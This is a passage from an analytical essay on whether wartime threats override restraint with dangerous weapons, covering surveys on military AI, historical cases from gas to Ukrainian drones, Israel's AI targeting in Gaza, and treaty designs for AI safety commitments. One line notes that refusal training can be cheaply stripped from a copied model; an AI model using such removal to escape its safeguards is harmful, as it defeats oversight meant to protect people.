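American respondents have little reason to fear invasion, but people in Finland and Taiwan do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) included both places in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, the month Finland's withdrawal from the landmine ban took effect. On a scale of 1 to 7, respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey did not randomly vary the threat, so it can show which attitudes go together but not whether one causes another.

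The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, although its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. Support was higher in Taiwan than in the European countries, as expected if threats increase support, but it was also higher in China, which threatens Taiwan.

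In Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. The estimated difference was 0.05 points for each step on the seven-point trust scale, or 0.3 points between complete trust and complete distrust. The estimate was the same in Italy and Spain, neither of which borders Russia. Support differed by 2.7 points between people with the lowest and highest views of AI's benefits to society, and by about 1 point between those with the most dovish and most hawkish views of military force. A person's opinion of AI in general thus predicted support for military AI far better than distrust of Russia did.

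People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. Some may have reasoned that their country could not leave such a dangerous technology to its enemies, much as Frisch and Peierls argued about the atomic bomb. Others may have thought AI was important because it could have both good and bad effects. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

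The survey did not include Ukraine or Israel. A survey of Ukrainians could show whether people keep their opinions when they are under attack, since Ukrainians live with the danger that other respondents have to imagine. But researchers would need to separate the effect of the threat from that of four years of experience with drones that work.

### What respondents do not face

People who answer an online questionnaire are not in danger themselves. Sagan and Valentino acknowledged that their story could not recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945, and concluded that it was a conservative test of people's willingness to use the bomb. Anger and fear could plausibly raise support in a real war, but real danger also gives people reasons for caution that a story may leave out. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes experiments in the United States and India in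 which 37 to 54 per cent supported nuclear use, and notes that none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. Iran in the other studies could not retaliate in kind either. Fear of retaliation was a major reason why Germany did not use gas in 1945, so we can infer little from these results about a war between nuclear powers.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the nuclear experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment based on statements Donald Trump had made about nuclear weapons. Party loyalty could therefore influence responses, as it would in a real crisis, but respondents were still not in danger.

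The public also does not choose weapons. When Churchill wanted to use gas in 1944, he had to persuade his chiefs of staff, and Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950 with three advisers. Public opinion can make such decisions easier or harder to defend, but officials have more information and are answerable for the result. The limited evidence on people closer to the decision does not show that they think very differently. In the UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of serving soldiers and veterans rejected nuclear strikes on populated areas, the same share as the general public. However, most soldiers and veterans have never taken part in approving a weapon.

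### Threat or usefulness

Most of these experiments varied a weapon's benefits: its accuracy, its chance of success or the number of soldiers it would save. They seldom varied the danger facing the country. The terrorist laboratory in Syria in the study by Press and his colleagues does not threaten the United States with conquest, although Carpenter described their scenarios as putting national survival at stake. In the Iran scenario, American victory is certain.

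One comparison by Slovic and colleagues comes close to separating the two. In both versions the bomb would save 8,000 American soldiers, but in one it cut expected deaths from 8,000 to zero and in the other from 20,000 to 12,000. The second version produced less support, though it should have produced more if people were responding to the gravity of the situation. People seem to value removing a danger completely, and they may see the bomb as a failure if 12,000 soldiers still die.

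*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a more direct test, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about errors affected support in similar ways across the four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. An aggressive state can usually do more harm than a terrorist group, so the second result counts against a general effect of threat, though respondents may have found both enemies equally remote.

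The results therefore suggest that military usefulness raises support for a weapon, but they do not establish that threat does so in general. The best evidence for an effect of threat is that support rises when rivals are building the same weapon, but respondents may believe the weapon becomes more useful once the enemy has it. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because danger makes a weapon more useful. In the earlier calculation, the acute threat changed the decision only because it raised the gain from adopting the weapon from 20 to 50.

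An experiment could test whether a wartime threat weakens people's caution or only makes a risky weapon more useful. It could tell one group that their country had a 50 per cent chance of being conquered within a year and another group that the chance was 90 per cent. Both groups would be told that a new weapon would reduce that chance by 20 percentage points and carry the same risk of a disaster decades later. If the second group still supported the weapon more, the threat itself would be weakening people's caution.

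## What the cases share and where they differ

The table answers the five questions for all eight cases.

| Case | Threat and timing | Danger foreseen | Argument that carried the decision | Safeguards kept | Did restraint return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mines, 1914–1918 | Loss of Britain's sea supplies, most pressing in 1917 | Drifting mines that kill neutrals, even after the war | The enemy broke the rules first, and no other defence remained | Norwegian waters left clear; switches meant to disarm loose mines | Navies swept the mines, but the law barely changed |
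| Poison gas, 1915 and 1940 | 1915: a long war; 1940: invasion within weeks or months | Retaliation and the spread of gas along the front | 1915: gas would end the deadlock; 1940: troops on a beach are vulnerable | 1915: almost none; 1940: Churchill's later order never to begin | Yes, through the treaties of 1925 and 1993, with serious breaches |
| Atomic bomb | A German bomb within a few years, until late 1944 | 1940: fallout and civilian deaths; 1945: an arms race | Germany might get it first; later, ending the war with Japan | From August 1945, the president's express permission | No use since Nagasaki, but about 12,000 warheads remain |
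| Perimeter | An American strike on the leadership, at almost no notice | Accidental nuclear war | Someone had to be able to order retaliation | A human crew; activation only in a crisis | The military rejected the automatic version; the rest probably remains in service |
| Landmine ban | Ukraine: invasion under way; five other states: a possible Russian attack | Civilian deaths long after the fighting | Russia uses mines and never accepted the ban | Rules on recording and marking minefields | Not yet; Ukraine calls its suspension temporary |
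| Drones in Ukraine | Invasion under way | An arms race that includes AI | Ukraine had no choice, and Russia would not hold back | A rule that a person must verify targets, apparently with exceptions | Not yet |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | None to American survival | Unreliable autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, feared mainly by Anthropic | The military, not its supplier, decides on lawful uses | A Pentagon directive that the Pentagon can amend | Unsettled; two courts disagree |
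| AI developers' promises | Loss of the lead to a competitor | A catastrophe caused by advanced AI | Pausing alone helps less careful rivals | Risk reports; conditions for relaxing safeguards | In part; Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026 |

Only Ukraine clearly meets all three conditions for an override, both in suspending the landmine treaty and in testing drones that choose their own targets. Because one government made both decisions in the same war, they are weaker evidence than two separate cases would be.

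The idea that acute threats override caution has fewer complete examples than its fame suggests. The atomic bomb comes close, but the physicists who feared Germany in 1940 did not write about an arms race until 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Britain had warned about mines a decade before 1917, when it was losing the ships that fed it, but its admirals agreed to the mine barrage mainly to please the Americans. In 1940 British leaders planned to use gas first if Germany invaded, but Germany never landed.

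### Patterns in the table

In most of the cases, a belief about a rival determined the decision. Truman asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and Anthropic dropped its promise because of what competitors might do. The main exception is the Pentagon's dispute, which was about who had authority over the military.

Such beliefs about the enemy were often wrong. American scientists feared a bomb that Germany was not building. German planners in 1915 made the opposite mistake, adopting gas because they thought the Allies could not make enough chemicals to retaliate with gas of their own.

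Programmes also tended to continue after the original reason for them had gone. Work on the atomic bomb continued after American investigators found that Germany had none, and Perimeter is probably still in service 35 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. But American scientists stopped designing a radioactive poison once they judged a German attack of that kind unlikely, and the navies cleared the North Sea barrage within a year of the armistice.

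Adopters were more careful with safeguards that protected their own side. The Soviet military kept a crew in the Perimeter bunker because an accident would have killed Soviet citizens too, and a Ukrainian company doesn't let its machine guns fire by themselves because they might shoot Ukrainian soldiers. Neutral sailors in 1914 had less protection, since Britain soon stopped telling their governments where its mines lay.

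### Fear of retaliation in kind

Armies may hold back because they expect the enemy to reply with the same weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the present. It concludes that "the fear of enemy reprisal" restrains armies in the heat of war and that international disapproval does not. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one.

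Whether an enemy could retaliate in kind explains much of the history of gas warfare. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, Japan used it against China, and Iraq used it against Iran. None of the countries attacked could retaliate on a comparable scale. Germany did not use gas against the Allied armies, which could have, even in 1945.

But armies have also held back when they had no such retaliation to fear. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* lists wars in Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan in which a stronger side could have used gas but did not. It adds that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective. Japan had gas too, so that example is weaker than the others.

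British policy towards Japan is a better test. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because a gas war might have spread to India, which was poorly protected. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence, which fear of retaliation cannot explain.

Restraint cannot preserve a limit that the enemy has already broken. Germany laid mines in the North Sea before Britain did. Russia was already using landmines and testing autonomous drones, so Ukraine and its neighbours had no Russian restraint to preserve by holding back themselves.

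### Military usefulness

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to control it. States weigh that value against the weapon's "perceived horribleness", which covers needless suffering, indiscriminate harm and the risk of instability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely effective.

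A weapon's usefulness explains Ukraine's use of drones well. It also fits the British chiefs' refusal to start a gas war in 1944 and the Soviet refusal of an automatic trigger, which would have added little to deterrence. The survey experiments also fit this explanation, since usefulness raised support for a weapon more clearly than the severity of the threat did.

Military value is a weaker explanation for the barrage of 1918, which the Allies laid although most British commanders thought it a waste. The limited use of gas is also hard to explain this way. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas alone forces soldiers into masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and shoot. If military value alone decided the matter, they write, far more states would use gas.

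The explanation also becomes circular if the only evidence of a weapon's usefulness is whether armies adopt it or give it up. This problem is hard to avoid with Finland's new landmines, because nobody has measured how much they add to the weapons the treaty allowed.

### Stigma

The political scientist Richard Price asks why people came to see gas as worse than fire or shrapnel, which can cause as much suffering. He thinks the stigma grew out of political history and a good deal of luck, and that the chemistry of gas cannot explain it.

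In his account with Nina Tannenwald, delegates at The Hague in 1899 accepted the ban on gas shells largely because they thought it unimportant, since nobody had yet made such a shell. After the First World War, the chemical industry exaggerated the power of new gases to win tariffs, and supporters of gas warfare did the same to save their departments. The campaign frightened the public and strengthened demands for a ban.

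At the Washington conference of 1921 to 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a ban on first use anyway. Delegates agreed partly because they believed they were only restating existing law from 1899. The Geneva Protocol then built on the Washington text.

Price and Tannenwald trace how the stigma against gas grew through the excuses of those who broke the rule against using it. Germany argued in the First World War that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then its leaders said they supported the general ban.

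Stigma helps to explain why armies did not use gas in the wars where the enemy could not have retaliated in kind, and why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. But it has protected some people far better than others. Italy justified its gas attacks by claiming that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation. When Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas in 1988, he told critics that they lived "on a civilized continent".

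Price (2013) argued that the large gas attack in Syria that year was strengthening the taboo on chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and governments reacted with outrage. The attack on Douma five years later counts against this view. The theory is also hard to test if breaches can strengthen a taboo as well as weaken it.

A stigma takes time to form, and autonomous drones carried none comparable to those around gas and landmines when Ukraine began to test them. The existing stigmas gave way under pressure. Churchill and the head of the British army proposed using gas in 1940 despite the stigma against it, and the Finnish parliament voted by a large majority to leave the landmine ban even though campaigners had spent years stigmatising the weapons.

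### The habits of armed forces

In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro asks why enemies in the Second World War kept some limits and not others. Before the war, governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Britain and Germany faced the same stakes in all three areas, but only the limit on gas survived between them.

His answer is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. A service trains and plans for the weapons that suit those beliefs, and it readily uses enemy violations involving those weapons as a reason to escalate. When a violation involves a weapon the service dislikes, its officers play it down.

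Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, tests this on cases of accidental escalation. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. The evening was clear, and the captain had orders to respect the limits on submarine warfare. But German submariners had trained to attack aggressively and had little practice in telling types of ship apart. The sinking helped bring on unrestricted submarine warfare.

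By contrast, both sides showed restraint after accidents with gas. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. According to Legro, about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them poisoned. The Allies covered it up instead of blaming Germany. In 1939, Polish mustard gas had killsome German soldiers at a bridge near Jaslo. German officers assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.

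Legro compares seven situations, and by his own scoring military culture predicts the outcome in all of them. The rival theory that armed forces always push for escalation correctly predicts three. Legro devised the culture theory himself, but he draws much of his evidence about culture from pre-war training and planning, which makes the result more convincing than if he had fitted the theory to the outcomes afterwards.

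He also argues that Churchill turned to bombing cities partly because the air force had prepared for little else, which supports Bellamy's objection to Walzer. However, habit did little to restrain desperate leaders. Many German officers detested gas in 1915, but the army used it anyway. Legro describes the British army as hostile to gas, yet its head proposed using it on the beaches in 1940. The German army did not use its gas in 1945, even with defeat certain, but fear of retaliation explains that equally well.

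Ukraine's drone units developed during the war and have few older habits to overcome. Legro's theory would predict that they favour the weapon they formed around.

### Clear lines and ease of checking

Scharre and Lamberth argue that for a limit to work, states must not only want it but also agree on a clear line, be able to respect it in battle and be able to see whether others do. Agreement is easier when only a few states need to take part. Scharre and Lamberth also find that a rule's legal status makes almost no difference, and that formal inspections are unnecessary if states can observe one another by other means. The naval treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, perhaps because governments could see one another building battleships.

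Complete bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, since armies at war stretch the exceptions. The mine convention of 1907 was one of these weaker rules because it banned some uses of mines and allowed others. The rule on gas was clearer because it banned gas altogether.

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted the landmine treaty among the complete bans that had largely succeeded. Five members left within four years, although what the treaty banned was as clear as before. Better verification would not have kept them in, because Russia had never joined and was openly laying mines.

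Governments sometimes show restraint without any agreement. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects technologies that governments delayed or dropped for many reasons. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, was never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a weapon. Risk and treaty commitments mattered in some of Maas's cases, while others ended because of cost or a quarrel between ministries.

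Maas finds that projects are easier to stop when they take a long time, have an uncertain reward and produce nothing useful along the way. It also helps if a single institution controls the work or the public dislikes it. The automatic version of Perimeter fits this pattern fairly well, since one general's advice was reportedly enough to stop it. Ukrainian drones fit it badly because terminal guidance brought immediate benefits, many companies build the software, and each further step towards autonomy is useful by itself.

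None of these explanations covers all eight cases, but together they suggest that, under an acute threat, a limit should loosen fastest when it restricts something that looks useful, the enemy has no worse way left to retaliate, and the people it protects are on the other side. Stigma and habit should do little to preserve the limit at first, and more once the danger recedes.

### A check against Israel's targeting in Gaza

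That prediction was not based on Israel's use of AI to find targets after 7 October 2023, so this case can be used to check it, but only roughly, because the outcome was already known.

On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. By 1 p.m., about seven hours after the attack began, Israel's military leadership had loosened its rules on air strikes. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites a senior officer who said the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. The leadership also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

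| Date | Rule on strikes in Gaza |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars | Officers often had to expect no civilian deaths; they could sometimes risk five and rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters; warning shots became optional |
| 8 October 2023 | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
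| 10 October 2023 | No daily limit |
| 5 November 2023 | Officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | They needed it for nearly all strikes that deadly, except against the most senior commanders |
| 4 August 2026 | The highest level must approve every targeted killing |

The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and intelligence officers, under intense pressure to find more, turned to software. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", is meant to show when a target has reached a particular place. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of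 2014.

The published figures on human checking come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

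At 20 seconds each, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people had been wrongly marked. Officers working this way lacked the time and independent information needed for a real check.

The army disputes this account. GZERO Media reports that the army did not deny that Lavender exists but told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It told the Times that officers always verified the systems' output, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Three officers told the newspaper that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough, and at least eight said that the amount of checking varied. The army may be describing official policy, and the officers actual practice. All of the officers were anonymous, but they spoke to two separate investigations and their accounts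 broadly agreed.

By February 2026, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI tools. His own evidence casts some doubt on this. Two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily without AI. Software probably made it easier to find tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters at home and to treat each strike as a separate lawful decision.

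The speed of the change fits the prediction, and so does its direction, because the first rules to be dropped protected Palestinian civilians, and Hamas was already firing rockets at Israeli towns. Existing habits barely slowed the change. Those of the intelligence service may even have sped it up, since a 2021 book by an officer whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, had called for a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in choosing targets.

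That book also shows why this was not a full override. Its author saw slow human decisions as the problem, and there is no sign that the leaders who loosened the rules had recorded a fear of AI targeting. Anger may also have contributed to the change. Five senior officers used the same slang phrase, meaning to attack without restraint, to describe the mood in the army. It is unclear from the evidence how much was due to a wish for revenge and how much to fear for the country's survival.

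Restraint returned slowly and incompletely. Israel first tightened its rules after four weeks, amid an international outcry and as the air force began to save ammunition. In early 2024, mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians, far more than before the war. Israel National News' *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (2026) reported the rule of 4 August, which came almost 34 months after the first order. According to NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, must give approval in person. The rule limits who can authorise a killing, but it does not require analysts to check the software's suggestions any more carefully.

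### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases are too few to separate five explanations. Several of the explanations often predict the same result, as fear of retaliation and military culture do for Germany in 1945. The cases also influenced one another. The men who negotiated over gas in the 1920s remembered Ypres, and James Franck, who warned about the atomic bomb, had served in Haber's gas unit.

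A bigger problem is that these cases are famous, and weapons usually become famous because somebody built them. Maas points out that the public remembers new weapons and failed treaties far better than abandoned projects. Later writers may also assume that a project stopped because it could never have worked. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study.

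Historians could greatly overestimate how often governments under acute threat adopt dangerous technologies if they know about most of the adoptions but few of the refusals. Suppose that governments considered 40 such technologies, adopted 10 and declined 30. Historians who knew about eight of the adoptions and three of the refusals would calculate an adoption rate of 73 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent.

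Maas's list cannot correct this by itself, because many of its entries concern peacetime, and some, such as French hovertrains, have nothing to do with war. The useful cases would be those in which a government at risk of defeat believed a weapon would work but rejected it because of a later danger. Such a refusal might be recorded only in the minutes of a secret committee.

Secrecy also hides adoptions. The Israeli order of 7 October went unreported for more than 14 months, and the only public evidence for the drone attack near Bakhmut is one engineer's account. The known cases probably overstate how often threats override caution, though by an unknown amount.

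## Keeping AI safety commitments in a war between major powers

The 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. They had discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and any one party could block a decision. The outcome indicates what the major military powers will accept while they are not fighting each other. They would probably accept less if they were.

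### The Geneva decision

Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross disagrees that existing law is sufficient. The conference's chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding text.

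Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed during the week.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
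| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which can be a treaty or a set of guidelines. Government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. Russia and the United States can each block a binding version.

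Russia did the most to weaken the final text. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States, which had helped dilute earlier drafts. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the mandate "a significant step forward". That is fair only compared with the previous decade, when the parties had not even agreed to draft an instrument.

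Seven states, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, had wanted a treaty within a year. Ukraine was not among them, although Zelensky had told the United Nations a year earlier that rules were urgent. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) groups Ukraine with the European and NATO states. These countries were divided, since Britain, France and Germany proposed talks that would leave the legal status open. Ukraine was testing self-targeting drones, which gave it an obvious reason not to hurry, but it may have wanted a treaty on a slower timetable.

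States that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, recommends this approach and cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in the current war. Lithuania withdrew from the convention in 2025. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatize them over time, but it would bind few of the states likely to fight a major war.

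### What existing law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a company sells one version of a model to hospitals and another to an army, the Act covers only the first. In wartime, a government could therefore exempt a system from the Act by reserving it for the armed forces, without changing the law.

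The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence entirely. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided these comply with international law. Because military use was outside the scope of both texts from the start, neither needs an emergency clause, and war puts little pressure on their rules. The rules also do little to limit what armies do.

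War does not automatically cancel obligations under treaties that cover weapons. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not settle how war affects treaties, so in 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed non-binding rules. These would let a state defending itself suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its right of self-defence, but would bar an aggressor from suspending or leaving a treaty if it would benefit from doing so.

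The Vienna Convention allows two other grounds for suspending or leaving a treaty. A state can claim a fundamental change of circumstances, as Ukraine did with the landmine ban, unless the change resulted from its own breach of an obligation to the other parties. It can also suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach, if that breach radically changes every party's position. The second rule suits arms control, where complying can be dangerous if the other side cheats. These rules do not cover an AI developer's public promises, which are not treaties.

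### What the major powers want

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons it preferred guidelines to binding rules. China has endorsed a ban on some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 working paper it described the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it.

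Britain has taken a position between the campaigners and the United States. It was willing to negotiate in Geneva without settling whether the result would be binding. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. Britain declined partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security.

China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. That month Horowitz, whose surveys tested support for autonomous weapons, warned that UN negotiations might lose touch with what was happening on the ground. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to their rivalry and their wish to preserve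 military advantage and status. On this account, they resist limits even without facing an acute threat, because each expects the others to continue.

### Making a commitment harder to abandon

A treaty can protect a commitment by barring states from leaving during a conflict, as Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention does. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 go further, because a state that renounces them while at war remains bound until peace is made and the people they protect have been released and returned. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

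A bar on wartime exit encourages states that fear war to leave early, as Finland did. Drafters could lengthen the notice period to two years, which would force a government to decide long before it knew whether war was coming. But some governments would then leave on weaker evidence, and others would never join. For AI, the notice period also has to be long compared with the time it takes to build a new system, because a 90-day warning would help little if a rival needed a year to respond.

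A second design allows emergency exceptions but makes them expire. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report the use of force to Congress within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe how presidents have avoided the limit. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply.

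Leaders can also come to renew exceptions routinely. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and put several of its powers into ordinary law when it ended two years later. If an exception expires after 90 days unless renewed, and leaders renew it nine times out of ten, it will last about two and a half years on average.

A wartime exception to an AI safety commitment is harder to prolong if it expires without a vote to renew it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could not use its veto to prevent this, because the sanctions returned if the Council passed no resolution. They returned in September 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. A suspended AI safeguard could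 likewise return after 90 days unless a legislature voted to extend the suspension. The people who requested the suspension should not decide whether to renew it.

### Checking what a rival is doing

Some limits apply only while each side can verify that the other is complying. The competitor clauses in AI developers' safety commitments have a similar structure but do not provide for inspections. A 1936 naval treaty between Britain, France and the United States limited battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed an increase if another country built larger ones. This clause kept the treaty in force for a time, but Japan's refusal to say what it was building was enough for the three countries to raise the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938.

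Conditional limits have worked better when inspectors had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

No comparable test exists for AI. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to believe that the systems it knows about are safe and that there are no secret ones. Safety is hard to show without revealing how the systems work. Even then, anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests, so inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had altered it. Ruling out secret systems may require tracking most of a country's computing power, and a country at war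 would be unlikely to let its enemy's inspectors do that.

Governments can also collect their own intelligence. In the earlier calculation, a state waited when it put the chance of its rival adopting a weapon at 50 per cent, but reversed that decision when a report raised its estimate to 80 per cent. A report from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise the estimate by that much. If a separate, equally reliable source then reports the opposite, the estimate falls back to 50 per cent and the state waits. A second report from the original source would add much less, because it might repeat the same mistake.

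In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it was far behind. This removed the fear, but the United States still carried on with a large missile programme. With AI, governments may also misread who controls a rival's technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

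Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control because diplomats cannot verify promises about systems that nobody can yet measure. They want researchers to define dangerous military capabilities precisely and build tools to detect them. They also propose limiting the computing power used for military AI, because they hypothesize that computing power predicts danger more closely there than in civilian AI. They have not tested this hypothesis, and it looks doubtful for drones such as those in Zaporizhzhia, which ran on a computer costing a few hundred dollars.

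A historical model for contact between AI researchers in rival countries is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found them in 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. The conferences kept experts talking when governments would not, and some of their ideas reached negotiators. But secrecy had prevented Rotblat from telling his Manhattan Project colleagues why he was leaving. Many AI researchers work for companies with military contracts and could face similar restrictions in a war, so they would need to agree on methods and make contact with foreign colleagues beforehand.

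Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which increase openness without reducing weapons. For example, governments could agree on how to explain an accident involving an AI weapon so that the other side doesn't mistake it for an attack.

### Limits built into the machine

A technical limit still works after the people who promised it change their minds, as long as they cannot remove it. The mines that the United States sent to Ukraine can no longer detonate once their batteries run down. The pressure switches meant to disarm North Sea mines that broke loose in 1918 were less reliable, so militaries have to test such devices in realistic conditions.

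Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce agreed limits on the advanced AI systems they run. Patell and Guest report an estimate that these chips could take several years to develop. They also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after sensing an enemy attack. The closest precedent is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. These locks restrain individual officers but not a government that holds the codes.

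An active shield has to detect whether an attack has happened. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. A geographical limit is simpler because the weapon only has to detect its own location. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering another country's airspace. But a rival would also need to know that the missile's owner had no unrestricted missiles in reserve.

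Patell and Guest also discuss automatic punishment, such as cutting power to a country's military data centres if sensors detect that it has struck first. As with the automatic version of Perimeter, a faulty sensor could be disastrous, because it could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong, possibly while that country was under attack.

### Rules that cost little to keep

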